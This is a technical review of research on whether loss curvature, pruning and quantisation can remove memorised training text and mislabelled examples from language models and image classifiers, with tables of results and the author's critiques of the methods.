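Finding such directions in a real network takes a lot of computation, because the Fisher matrix has a row and a column for every weight. A weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million weights, so its Fisher matrix would have a trillion entries. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, use an existing approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). They apply it to the feed-forward layers of language models and vision transformers, in four steps:

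1. They run a sample of training data through the network, about 20 million tokens for the language models. At each weight matrix $W$, they record the activations $a$ going in and the gradients $g$ that arrive at its output.
2. They average the products of these numbers to get two much smaller matrices, $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$. The Fisher matrix for $W$ is then approximately $F\approx G\otimes A$, where $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of $G$ by the whole of $A$.
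3. They find the eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and the eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$. Each pair defines a component $u_iv_j^\top$, which is a matrix the same size as $W$ and has a curvature of about $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The original matrix is a weighted sum of these components, with coefficients $C_{ij}=u_i^\top Wv_j$.
4. They keep the components with the highest curvature until these account for a chosen share of the total. They set the coefficients of the rest to zero and rebuild $W$.

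For example, let the eigenvalues be 4 and 1 for $G$, and 3 and 1 for $A$. The four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Keeping at least 75% of the curvature requires the first two components. Keeping 60% requires only the first, so an edit can discard the other three.

The gradients come from outputs sampled from the network's own predictions. The ranking therefore needs no labels and no list of memorised examples.

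K-FAC treats activations and gradients as if they varied independently, so its curvature estimate can be inaccurate for examples that combine unusual activations with unusual gradients. Ranking components by curvature also leaves out their coefficients, $C_{ij}$. Removing a component adds about $\tfrac12\lambda_i\mu_jC_{ij}^2$ to the loss, so removing a low-curvature component with a large coefficient may increase the loss more than removing a high-curvature one with a small coefficient.

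Before editing anything, Merullo and colleagues checked whether memorised passages rely more on low-curvature directions than other text does. They looked at the activations entering the feed-forward part of layer 22 in OLMo-2-7B, a language model whose training data is openly available. The lowest-curvature half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text, while the highest-curvature tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. Both kinds of text evidently use both ends of the range, but to different degrees.

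### Editing a language model

To test the edit on OLMo-2-7B, Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 training passages for which the model, given 64 tokens, could correctly produce the next 48. They chose the edit's settings on half of these passages and tested it on the other half. They also tested it on memorised historical quotes, where the model only had to supply the last eight tokens. The chosen edit kept 60% of the curvature in three layers towards the end of the model.

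They compared it with BalancedSubnet, which uses memorised passages to learn which individual weights to switch off, and with singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD also splits a weight matrix into components, but it ranks them by size and uses no data. The table shows how much text the model recited word for word after each edit.

| Method | Training passages recited | Quotes recited | Perplexity on other text |
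|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

Even when a continuation counted as recited if at least three quarters of it matched, the K-FAC version recited only 8.8% of the passages and 23.8% of the quotes, so its errors were more than small slips. The edit also raised perplexity by a fifth, so the components it removed were not entirely redundant for ordinary text.

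The result for quotes is more informative than the result for passages. BalancedSubnet, which was trained on other memorised passages, left most of the quotes intact, but the K-FAC edit suppressed most of them even though they weren't used to set it up. This suggests that many memorised texts rely on the same part of weight space. However, Merullo and colleagues did use memorised passages to choose which layers to change with the K-FAC edit.

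The comparison doesn't show that directions work better than weights, because BalancedSubnet and the K-FAC edit also differ in other ways. Most importantly, BalancedSubnet is trained to make the model fail on particular passages. A fairer test would score individual weights with the diagonal of the same Fisher matrix, then zero the lowest-scoring ones until perplexity reached 22.84. If the model still recited most of the quotes, that would be evidence that directions work better.

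SVD did about as well as K-FAC on the 7B model without using any information about curvature. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest components of a weight matrix may line up with the high-curvature directions, but they didn't test this directly. Alternatively, reciting 48 tokens exactly may be so delicate that removing many small components disrupts it, whichever ones are chosen. Removing random directions until perplexity rose by the same amount would help decide between these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

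Results for the 1-billion-weight version of the model are stronger evidence that curvature helps. K-FAC left 27.7% of the quotes intact, compared with 39.6% for SVD and 57.0% for BalancedSubnet. K-FAC and SVD had similar perplexities, 26.53 and 26.94, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain why K-FAC left fewer quotes intact than SVD. BalancedSubnet had the lowest perplexity of the three, 25.41.

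### Wrong labels in a vision transformer

Image classifiers allow a stricter test because a mislabelled image also has a correct label, which the network might predict once it stops predicting the wrong one. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet, with random labels on 10% of the training images. They then edited the feed-forward weights in the first and last blocks, keeping 75% of the curvature.

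| Method | Memorised labels given | True labels given for the same images | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| K-FAC | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

Validation accuracy is measured on images outside the training set. The paper also reports 68.7% for the unedited network, so K-FAC raised accuracy by between 3.0 and 4.7 points. A network trained without wrong labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered roughly a third to a half of the accuracy lost to wrong labels.

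This is better evidence than the reset experiments of Wei and colleagues. General damage to a network could make fragile memorised images fail first, but it would not normally improve accuracy on new images, so the edit must have removed something that was interfering with the general task. After the edit, the network also gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images, not far below its accuracy on new images.

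The forgetting was incomplete, because the network still gave the random labels 3.5% of the time. With a thousand classes, a network that had completely forgotten them would give them only about 0.1% of the time. Wrong labels are also the easiest kind of memorised content to remove without harm. The experiment does not show that the same edit would preserve accuracy on rare but correctly labelled images.

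The separation also depends on how much weight decay the network is trained with. Merullo and colleagues trained several versions with different amounts, and more weight decay generally made the high- and low-curvature directions differ more in how they responded to memorised and ordinary images.

### An exact test in a small classifier

K-FAC's approximations make it hard to tell whether an imperfect separation comes from the network or from the method. Bernstein and colleagues avoided this problem by using ResNet-20, an image classifier small enough that they could compute each layer's exact Fisher matrix. They added 500 images of pure noise with random labels to the CIFAR-10 training set, making it 1% larger. After training the network to 100% accuracy, they took one layer at a time and kept only the part of its weights in the $k$ directions with the highest curvature.

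In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on both training and test photographs. With that many directions, the network classified only about 30% of the noise images with their memorised labels, compared with 10% for guessing. This layer has 432 weights in the standard ResNet-20 design, so 45 directions are about a tenth of the total.

That result supports the dependence version of the claim but is weaker evidence about storage. The labels of 500 noise images amount to about 1,660 bits. Even at the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured in language models, the first layer's 432 weights could hold only about 1,560 bits, not enough for the labels even if they held nothing about the photographs. The later layers therefore probably store at least some of the labels. They may rely on fine detail from the first layer to tell the noise images apart.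 If so, trimming the first layer would remove that detail without erasing anything stored in the later layers.

In the last layer, accuracy on noise images, training photographs and test photographs rose together as $k$ increased, and the edit never separated them. About 5% of the directions held nearly all the information needed for every group. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the network represents noise images and photographs the same way by this stage. The vision transformer's last block was a good place to edit, but this needn't contradict the result here, because that block comes before the layer that produces the labels.

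Other measurements suggest that the low-curvature directions don't each belong to a single memorised image. Bernstein and colleagues measured how evenly the training images contribute to each direction. If $c_i$ is the curvature that image $i$ contributes to a direction and $n$ is the number of images, the participation ratio is

$$\Psi=\frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i c_i^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if all $n$ images contribute equally and $1/n$ if only one does. In the first layer, it fell by roughly a factor of ten between the highest and lowest directions. It would have fallen by a factor of about 50,000 if all the images had contributed equally to the highest directions and only one image had contributed to each of the lowest.

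They also computed the Fisher matrix for a single noise image and removed the nine directions with the highest curvature for that image. This lowered average accuracy on all the noise images from 100% to 75.6%. Accuracy on training photographs stayed at 100%, and test accuracy fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%. The noise images therefore share directions that photographs hardly use.

Part of the separation may therefore be between noise images and photographs. The two look so different that a network could process them using different directions in weight space whether or not it had to memorise the noise labels. One test would be to add images equally unlike photographs whose labels follow a simple rule, such as noise labelled by its average colour. If trimming the first layer also reduced accuracy on these images, low curvature would indicate unusual inputs and not specifically memorisation.

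### Mislabelled photographs

Mislabelled photographs avoid this problem because they look like any other photographs. Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label. They then repeated the edits with two Fisher matrices, one computed only on correctly labelled images and the other on a sample of the full training set.

In the first layer, both versions affected the two groups of images differently, although neither removed the wrong labels completely. In a convolutional layer near the end of the network, the version based on clean images separated the groups well, and the network gave the true labels of mislabelled images far more often than chance. The version based on the full training set separated the groups less. When the team trimmed the whole network at once, the version based on clean images still separated the groups clearly, but the version based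 on the full training set no longer did.

The calculation uses the probabilities the network assigns to each class, not the wrong labels, so the two matrices differ only in whether they include the mislabelled images. A tenth of the images can have a large effect if they contribute more than their share, as the mislabelled tenth did to the gradients in Maini and colleagues' networks.

This limits the method's practical use for wrong labels, because someone who can compute the clean version already knows which labels are correct and could retrain on those. Memorised passages in a language model may be easier to handle, because they will have little influence on the ranking if they make up only a small part of the text sample used to measure curvature.

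Mislabelled and correctly labelled images contribute in a constant ratio across the first layer's directions, which is also evidence against a simple split. If the network had stored the wrong labels mainly in low-curvature directions, mislabelled images should have made up a larger share of the contributions there. Yet trimming those directions still affected the two groups of images differently.

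Fragility could explain this, if mislabelled images depend on the same directions as other images but have smaller margins. A second explanation is that curvature describes very small changes to the weights, while trimming sets whole components to zero. Bernstein and colleagues point out this mismatch and leave open why such large changes do so little harm to the general task.

### Memorised rules

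Fragility explains the results from a small transformer less well. Bernstein and colleagues trained it on sequences of pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ contains five numbers and $y=w^\top x$. This rule is fixed within a sequence but changes between sequences, so the network has to infer it from the earlier pairs. The network got worse at inferring new rules as it memorised the limited set of rules it was trained on.

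Trimming the feed-forward layer in the second of the network's three blocks made the network worse on the memorised rules and better on new ones. This closed roughly half the gap to the performance it would have had if training had stopped at the best moment. Trimming any other layer made the network worse on both.

Because performance on new rules improved, the edit must have done more than damage a fragile skill. The trained network still had the ability to infer rules, but the memorised rules were interfering with it. The result also shows that direction and location can both matter, since the memorised rules occupied low-curvature directions but removing them helped in only one layer.

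The network never saw the rules themselves, so it could memorise one only by finding what many sequences had in common. A memorised rule therefore differs from a memorised passage of text or a single odd photograph. The experiment shows that low-curvature directions can hold something learned from many examples, provided that the network uses it in only a small part of its work.

### High curvature for one example, low curvature on average

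Several other studies treat high curvature as a sign of memorisation, which seems to contradict all this. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured how sharply the loss for a training image curves when its pixels change slightly. They nudged every pixel up or down at random, recorded how much the gradient changed, and averaged the results over all of training.

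The images with the highest curvature were often mislabelled, ambiguous or rare. When Garg's team deliberately mislabelled between 1% and 10% of the images in three datasets, curvature ranked a mislabelled image above a clean one in 84% to 100% of comparisons. The team's curvature scores also had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores for CIFAR-100, and 0.72 for ImageNet. Cosine similarity makes the match look closer than it is, because two unrelated lists of positive numbers can easily reach 0.5. Still, the results for mislabelled images leave little doubt that curvature and memorisation are connected.

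*Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) adds theoretical support by proving that an example's memorisation score has an upper limit that rises linearly with its curvature. The theorem sets only a maximum, so an example with high curvature may still have a low score.

These studies change the input, while K-FAC and the Fisher matrix describe changes to the weights. For a network with one weight and a loss of $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$, the curvature is $w^2$ with respect to the input and $x^2$ with respect to the weight, so the two can differ widely. Merullo and colleagues argue that this difference isn't the main issue, because a network that recognises an example only by its exact details will be sensitive to changes in either the input or the weights.

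Second, they measure one example at a time, while the K-FAC ranking averages over many. This difference matters in the network with two weights, where an odd example alone has a curvature of 2 for changing the weights in opposite directions and zero for changing them together. An ordinary example has the reverse. Averaged over the whole dataset, the curvature is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 for changing the weights together and 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 for changing them in opposite directions, which are the two eigenvalues.

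If we make the inputs of the odd examples three times as large, each odd example has a curvature of 18, nine times that of an ordinary one, but the average curvature along its direction is still only 0.18. A memorised example can therefore be far more sensitive than others and still depend on a direction that looks unimportant in the average. Merullo and colleagues give essentially this explanation, writing that the sharp directions of individual examples "largely cancel in the average". "Are diluted" would be more accurate than "cancel", because contributions to the Fisher matrix are never negative and so cannot cancel.

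If a direction matters to a fraction $f$ of the examples and has a curvature of $c$ for each of them, its average curvature is $fc$. Memorised content therefore ends up in low-curvature directions only if it is rare enough to offset its high curvature per example. A group that makes up 1% of the data contributes as much to the average as the other 99% if its curvature per example is 99 times as high.

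Some rare groups of training examples contribute heavily to the directions with the highest curvature. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (2023) measured the curvature of the loss on small groups of unusual training images, along the sharpest direction of the overall loss, and found it consistently much higher than on random training images. Keeping only the highest-curvature directions may therefore preserve some unusual content as well as shared patterns.

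*SANE* (2023) reports mixed evidence from small networks. In one regression task, the order of the three sharpest directions roughly matched how often the corresponding features appeared in the training data, as the averaging argument predicts. In another task, most of the sharpest directions affected only a small region of the inputs.

Curvature for a single example is a limited sign of memorisation because it changes during training. Garg and colleagues found that the average curvature of training images rises at first, then falls once the network starts to overfit, because the network is by then so confident about these images that small changes barely affect the loss. The most memorised images kept a higher curvature than average throughout, but curvature measured only at the end of training matched Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores less well.

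In image generators, the connection is weaker for individual images. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked the curvature of the loss with respect to the input as they trained diffusion models on faces and on ImageNet pictures. For the faces, average curvature on training and held-out images began to diverge at about the time the model started to copy more of its training images. But once the model was copying all of them, an image's own curvature did not predict how often the model reproduced it.

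In a language model, a passage that appears many times in the training data has a larger $f$ in the product $fc$, so the directions it depends on should have a higher average curvature and be more likely to survive the edit. The results for OLMo-2-7B fit this prediction, since 16.1% of the quotes survived compared with 3.4% of the passages, and famous quotes probably appear in many documents. However, the quotes required only eight correct tokens, which could explain the difference on its own. In the sample outputs that Merullo and colleagues published, the edited model still continued the preamble to the United States Constitution correctly. Given "Double, double toil and trouble" from *Macbeth*, it repeated "toil and trouble" instead of supplying the next line, as the original model had.

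## Does pruning make a language model recite less of its training text?

Pruning reduces recitation, in some experiments by more than 90%. But the parts removed may have had no special connection with the memorised text, because almost any damage to a model can break an exact recitation.

### Switching off spare attention heads

The experiment closest to the claim about redundant parameters is the one by Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro. They switched off the attention heads that a benchmark could spare, then counted how many training passages the model still recited. Memorised text played no part in choosing the heads. To set the switch $\alpha_h$ for each head, they kept all the weights frozen and minimised

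$$\max(0,\;L_{\text{pruned}}-L_{\text{original}})+\lambda\sum_h\sigma(\alpha_h),$$

where $L$ is the loss on the benchmark, $\sigma(\alpha_h)$ is near 1 for a head that is on and near 0 for one that is off, and $\lambda$ is 0.0001. The loss term stays at zero as long as pruning does no harm on the benchmark. They measured the final perplexity on a separate part of the same benchmark.

The passages for GPT-2-XL came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For each of two Pythia models, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro took 20,000 passages from public lists of text that the model recites. As a control, they removed the same number of heads at random, five times, and averaged the results. The table shows recitation of 32 tokens after a 32-token prompt. Each group of three figures covers the original model, the model with its spare heads removed, and the model with randomly chosen heads removed.

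| Model | Benchmark | Heads removed | Perplexity on that benchmark | Passages recited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | WikiText-103 | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08 / 9.16 / 146.82 | 5,540 / 473 / 330 |
| GPT-2-XL | LAMBADA | 558 of 1,200 | 25.97 / 25.09 / 91.38 | 5,540 / 1,133 / 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | WikiText-103 | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56 / 7.32 / 18.30 | 20,000 / 2,875 / 4,326 |
| Pythia-2.8B | LAMBADA | 249 of 1,024 | 17.35 / 17.51 / 33.24 | 20,000 / 6,995 / 7,326 |
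| Pythia-6.9B | WikiText-103 | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90 / 6.73 / 17.20 | 20,000 / 3,500 / 4,751 |
| Pythia-6.9B | LAMBADA | 244 of 1,024 | 14.80 / 14.95 / 29.40 | 20,000 / 7,222 / 7,503 |

Pruning 61% of GPT-2-XL's attention heads reduced the number of passages it recited by 91.5% and improved its perplexity on WikiText-103. Removing heads at random reduced recitation further, to 330 passages, but also ruined the model's predictions. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro point out that a badly damaged model will fail to recite anything, so the count has to be read alongside the perplexity.

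The GPT-2-XL figures for randomly removed heads may contain an error, because the counts are identical for both benchmarks at all three passage lengths, even though one control removed 729 heads and the other 558. The Pythia results are a safer comparison and more favourable to the claim. Pythia-2.8B predicted WikiText-103 much less accurately after losing 396 random heads than after losing 396 spare ones, yet it recited more passages. This suggests that recitation does not simply decline with general ability, since the more damaged model would then have recited less. Pythia-6.9B shows the same pattern.

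This suggests that the heads that can be removed with little harm to performance on WikiText-103 matter more for recitation than for that performance. The evidence is not strong, because the gap between spare and random heads is small for LAMBADA, and for 50-token passages it nearly disappears even with WikiText-103. Averages over five random selections can also mislead, since one badly damaged network could account for much of the perplexity and a less damaged one for much of the recitation.

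### Spare for encyclopedia articles

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report perplexity only on the benchmark they used to choose the heads. They do not report LAMBADA results for heads chosen on WikiText-103, or vice versa, and they do not report loss on ordinary text from the training data. They acknowledge that two benchmarks may not reflect broader abilities.

This gap matters because the memorised passages are a different kind of text from the benchmark. A head that helps with web pages but not with encyclopedia articles counts as redundant on WikiText-103. Switching it off would make the model worse at web pages in general, so it would also recite fewer of them. This is more plausible because GPT-2-XL's perplexity fell by 9%, although the fitting procedure required only that pruning do no harm. The switches therefore probably adapted the model to encyclopedia text.

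Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also found that switching off either of two different sets of spare heads reduced recitation. They conclude that memorisation is spread across the attention heads rather than confined to a narrow subset. In GPT-2-XL, however, the two sets contain 729 and 558 of the model's 1,200 heads, so they must share at least 87. The shared heads could cause much of the reduction. Switching off only those heads would test this.

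The experiment also does not show that the heads store the passages. In GPT-2-XL, about two thirds of each layer's weights are in the feed-forward part, which this pruning does not change. The heads may only carry information that the model needs to retrieve a passage stored elsewhere.

### One wrong token ends a recitation

An exact recitation requires every token to be right. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, write the probability that a model continues a prompt with a particular passage as a product over its tokens:

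$$p_z=\prod_t \Pr(z_t\mid z_{<t}),$$

where $z_t$ is a token of the passage and $z_{<t}$ is everything before it. Because the probabilities multiply, small losses add up quickly. Suppose that pruning leaves each token of a passage correct with probability $q$, independently of the others. The whole passage then survives with probability $q^T$, where $T$ is its length:

| Chance that each token survives | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 50 tokens |
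|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 85% | 72% | 61% |
| 0.95 | 44% | 19% | 8% |
| 0.90 | 19% | 3% | 0.5% |

Damage anywhere in the network that spoils one token in twenty eliminates four fifths of all 32-token recitations but barely changes perplexity. If the probability of every correct token fell by 5%, a perplexity of 10.08 would rise to 10.61, while the chance of sampling a given 32-token passage would fall by 81%. The number of exact recitations can therefore drop almost to zero even if memorised text has no special location.

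After head pruning, GPT-2-XL still recited 473 passages, which corresponds to getting each token right about 93% of the time. The figures for the Pythia models are 94 to 95%. One error about every 14 to 19 tokens is therefore enough to produce the reported drop.

But compounding can only amplify damage that already exists, and the pruning did no measurable harm on WikiText-103. So the pruned models became worse either at web text generally or at memorised text in particular.

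The simple model also wrongly predicts that pruning removes a larger share of longer recitations. Pruned GPT-2-XL kept 5.6% of its 16-token recitations, 8.5% of the 32-token ones and 23% of the 50-token ones. The longer tests used longer prompts, which give the model more context. They also included only passages that the original model could recite at greater length, and these may be more firmly memorised.

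### Confidence and attention

A typical token in a memorised passage scores far above its rivals, whereas memorised images may be fragile because the right label scores only slightly higher than the others. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens at each position the model generated. In the original Pythia-2.8B, the average gap was 8.79 for memorised passages, which makes the top token about 6,600 times as probable as the runner-up. For other passages it was 2.01, or about 7 times as probable. Recitations of text are still fragile because the model must get many tokens in a row right, including the few where the gap is small.

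After pruning for WikiText-103, the average gap on memorised passages fell to 3.60, while the gap on other passages fell slightly, to 1.86. For GPT-2-XL, the gap fell from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorised passages and from 2.02 to 1.76 on other passages. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that pruning selectively disrupts the mechanism behind recitation.

Much of the drop in the average gap could be a result of the model losing the memorised passage rather than its cause. Once a pruned model departs from the passage, it generates ordinary text, which has small gaps. If Pythia-2.8B still had a gap of 8.79 on a quarter of the positions and 1.86 on the rest, the average would be 3.6. Feeding the model the original passage token by token, instead of its own output, would avoid this problem.

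Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also measured how often attention heads were "saturated", meaning that they put more than 95% of their attention on a single token. Before pruning, heads in GPT-2-XL were saturated 1.76 times as often on memorised passages as on others, and pruning reduced this ratio to 1.32. In Pythia-2.8B, the ratio fell from 1.40 to 1.22. Saturated heads also tended to focus on the same token when the text was memorised. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro propose that many heads together push the model towards the memorised continuation, and that removing some of them weakens this effect. They describe this evidence as correlational.

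Their figures show that pruning also changed how GPT-2-XL processed ordinary text. Entropy, a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention, rose from 1.27 to 3.53 per head on memorised passages and from 1.30 to 3.43 on ordinary ones. The 471 remaining heads had a higher total entropy than all 1,200 had before, so they must have changed how they attend, and the rise can't be merely because pruning left the least focused heads. Only the model's loss on ordinary web text would show whether it also became worse at predicting such text.

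### Telling memorised text from predictable text

The most useful test would compare a pruned model's loss on memorised text with its loss on new text that was equally predictable to the original model. Whole passages are difficult to match because new text is rarely as predictable as memorised text. Single tokens are easier to match because any text contains some that a model can predict with near certainty, such as the second half of a long word. Researchers could pair each memorised token with a new one that, before pruning, had the same probability and the same gap to the next most likely token.

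Suppose that memorised text and other text both start with an average loss of 0.02 per token, which gives a 32-token passage a 53% chance of appearing in full when the model samples. If pruning heads raises the loss to 0.10 for both, that chance falls to 4%, but the loss has risen no more for memorised text than for other text. If the loss rises to 0.10 only for memorised text, the pruned heads mattered especially to memorisation.

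Another approach is to use a second model as a reference. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, compare the model with one that has seen less of the text in question:

$$\omega_t=\log p_{\text{model}}(z_t\mid z_{<t})-\log p_{\text{reference}}(z_t\mid z_{<t}).$$

Both models predict the word "is" in "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", so $\omega_t$ is near zero for that word, but only the model trained on the number predicts its digits. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top 10% of tokens accounted for 30 to 89% of the total positive difference. A recitation may therefore depend on a few tokens, whereas in the simple model all tokens are equally at risk. Measuring $\omega_t$ before and after head pruning would show whether the model had lost its advantage on those few tokens.

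Probabilities also reveal memorised text that a count of exact matches misses. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 1 13B on a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The model did not reproduce the passage exactly when it always chose the most likely next token, so the usual test would count the passage as non-memorised. But under a common sampling method, the model had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text. The head-pruning counts could have missed some memorised passages in the same way. Computing these probabilities requires only one pass through each passage, so it would be practical for pruned models.

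### Choosing weights with the memorised text in hand

*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) introduced BalancedSubnet, the method that Merullo and colleagues compared with their K-FAC edit. BalancedSubnet uses an on/off mask over individual weights, chosen to raise the loss on known memorised passages while keeping it low on a random sample of other text. In an earlier version, called Subnet, the mask is chosen only to raise the loss on the memorised passages.

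In a very small model trained on number sequences, some deliberately corrupted, BalancedSubnet reduced recitation of the corrupted sequences from 34.73% to 0.06%. Accuracy on clean sequences fell only from 96.98% to 96.11%. The table shows the results for Pythia and a later test by Zhang and colleagues.

| Method | Pythia-2.8B: recited | Pythia-2.8B: perplexity | Pythia-6.9B: recited | Pythia-6.9B: perplexity |
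|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.47% | 21.98 | 89.31% | 19.46 |
| Subnet | 9.90% | 30.08 | 3.17% | 29.41 |
| BalancedSubnet | 9.11% | 23.02 | 6.53% | 22.73 |
| BalancedSubnet, as tested by Zhang and colleagues | 5.94% | 31.52 | 86.73% | 17.15 |

In Pythia-2.8B, Subnet and BalancedSubnet suppressed about the same amount of recitation, but Subnet did far more harm to the model's performance on other text. It is evidently not hard to find a set of weights whose removal stops recitation, and most of the difficulty is in finding a set that the model doesn't need for other text. BalancedSubnet's success shows that such a set can exist, which supports the removal version of the claim.

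This is weaker evidence that memorised text is special, because the method searches directly for weights with these two properties. The search was not also run on ordinary passages for comparison, and neither were Chang and colleagues' neuron removals.

The method is also limited because it needs known passages. For each Pythia model, Sakarvadia and colleagues used 505 passages released by Chang and colleagues. The reported percentages correspond to whole numbers of passages out of 505 (46 passages is 9.11%), so the test seems to include the passages they used to fit the mask. The need for known passages was a problem in Merullo and colleagues' test, where BalancedSubnet left most of the memorised quotes intact.

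Merullo and colleagues add that BalancedSubnet mostly made the model produce nonsense when given memorised text, and sometimes did so with ordinary text. They attribute this to training the mask to raise the loss on memorised passages. A model that had forgotten a passage would be expected to continue it with something plausible, so the mask may work partly by making the model malfunction when it detects the passage.

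Zhang and colleagues got sharply different results with BalancedSubnet from those originally reported. After they applied it, Pythia-6.9B still recited almost all of the passages it had recited before, and Pythia-2.8B's perplexity rose by nearly ten points. The method's performance seems to depend heavily on its tuning.

### Removing the smallest weights

After simpler kinds of pruning, models often still recite much of the training text they recited before. In *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) removed the smallest weights from five Pythia models, without using any text to choose them, and tested each model on 5,000 training sequences. They pruned each model at two levels, and the table shows the average of both.

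| Model | Weights removed | Share of recitations left | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 10% and 15% | 18% | 24.41 → 29.16 |
| Pythia-410M | 15% and 20% | 35% | 14.78 → 20.17 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 20% and 30% | 32% | 9.32 → 10.04 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% and 40% | 50% | 8.23 → 9.02 |
| Pythia-12B | 35% and 45% | 64% | 7.42 → 8.20 |

After losing more than a third of its weights, the largest model still produced nearly two thirds of its earlier recitations, and its perplexity rose only modestly. This doesn't directly contradict the claim about redundant parameters, because the size of a weight is a poor measure of its importance.

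The figures for the smaller models are unreliable. Before pruning, Pythia-410M recited about 1.5% of the sequences in one set of results and 0.5% in the other, a difference as large as the reported effect of pruning. Some other entries appear to have misplaced decimal points. The two unpruned results for Pythia-12B are closer to each other, at about 2.3% and 2.1%.

When Gupta and colleagues pruned only the attention layers of Pythia-12B, 36% of its recitations remained. They infer that these layers store a considerable amount of information. However, perplexity also rose to 10.79, and that much general damage would reduce recitation wherever the passages were stored.

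### Rounding every weight

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which slightly alters nearly every weight but removes none. It is a useful comparison for pruning because it damages the network without targeting a particular part. In *Bits and Memories*, Sasi (2026) tested quantisation on three Pythia models, using passages from the public lists of text that the models recite.

Rounding to eight bits made little difference. The table shows the results for NF4, a common four-bit format. Perplexity was measured on the Pile, the public dataset used to train the Pythia models.

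| Model | Share of recitations left | Perplexity on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 39% | 12.27 → 17.33 |
| Pythia-410M | 27% | 8.88 → 15.35 |
| Pythia-1B | 72% | 7.58 → 7.90 |

Sasi concludes that quantisation does not protect against recitation, and that recitations survive better in larger models. The share that survived fell and then rose as model size increased, so three models are not enough to establish a trend, although the pruning results for models of up to 12 billion weights also suggest better survival in larger models.

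Sasi also argues that memorised text sits in a part of the weights that is more sensitive to rounding. The argument rests on a measure called selectivity,

$$s=\frac{\log m}{\log c},$$

where $m$ is the share of recitations left and $c$ is the original perplexity divided by the new one. Sasi takes a value above 1 to mean that memorisation is decaying faster than general ability. The values for the quantised models range from 1.5 to 8.

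Selectivity above 1 is not evidence that memorised text has a special location, because the effect of rounding compounds over the tokens in a passage. If rounding raised the loss equally on every token, memorised or not, each token's probability would fall by the same factor, $c$. The probability of sampling a 32-token passage would then fall by a factor of $c^{32}$, and selectivity based on that probability would be 32. The expected selectivity is lower when the model always picks the most likely token, as in Sasi's test, because a token can lose some probability and still be the most likely.

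The errors seem to be spread unevenly, with some passages going wrong early and others recited in full. At full precision, Pythia-410M got an average of about 28 of the 32 tokens right before its first mistake. After four-bit rounding, the average was about 12, and the model recited 22.8% of the passages in full. If every token had been equally likely to go wrong, that share of full recitations would imply an average of about 16.

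Quantisation also gives a rough idea of how much general damage would be needed to explain the head-pruning results. Pythia-2.8B recited 14% of its passages after losing its spare heads. Pythia-410M recited 16% after quantisation to a cruder four-bit format, and its perplexity on the Pile more than doubled, from 8.88 to 20.59. The 1B model lost more recitations for each rise in perplexity. Extrapolating its results to 14% recitation gives a perplexity rise of about 30 to 40%. If head pruning works only through general damage, Pythia-2.8B's perplexity on the Pile should have risen by at least that much. A much smaller rise would be good evidence that recitation depends especially on the spare heads.

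## Which useful abilities are lost along with memorised text?

One edit that suppressed recitation also made a language model much worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. Image classifiers trained without certain memorised images get more rare cases wrong. Most of the experiments on recitation used perplexity to check for damage, but perplexity is an average and can stay almost flat when a model loses a skill that only a few passages require. Detecting such a loss requires testing each skill separately.

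### Arithmetic and facts suffer most

Merullo and colleagues tested OLMo-2-7B after applying their K-FAC edit, which removes low-curvature components from the weights. For closed-book questions, the model had to rely on what it had learned in training, while open-book questions came with a text containing the answer. The edited model kept 95 to 106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning, 93 to 99% on open-book questions, 74 to 86% on closed-book questions and 66 to 74% on mathematics. The table gives accuracy on some of the benchmarks and compares the edit with BalancedSubnet, which switches off individual weights.

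| Benchmark | Original | K-FAC | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| TriviaQA, with an encyclopedia page supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, mostly reasoning puzzles | 49.9% | 47.5% | 46.3% |
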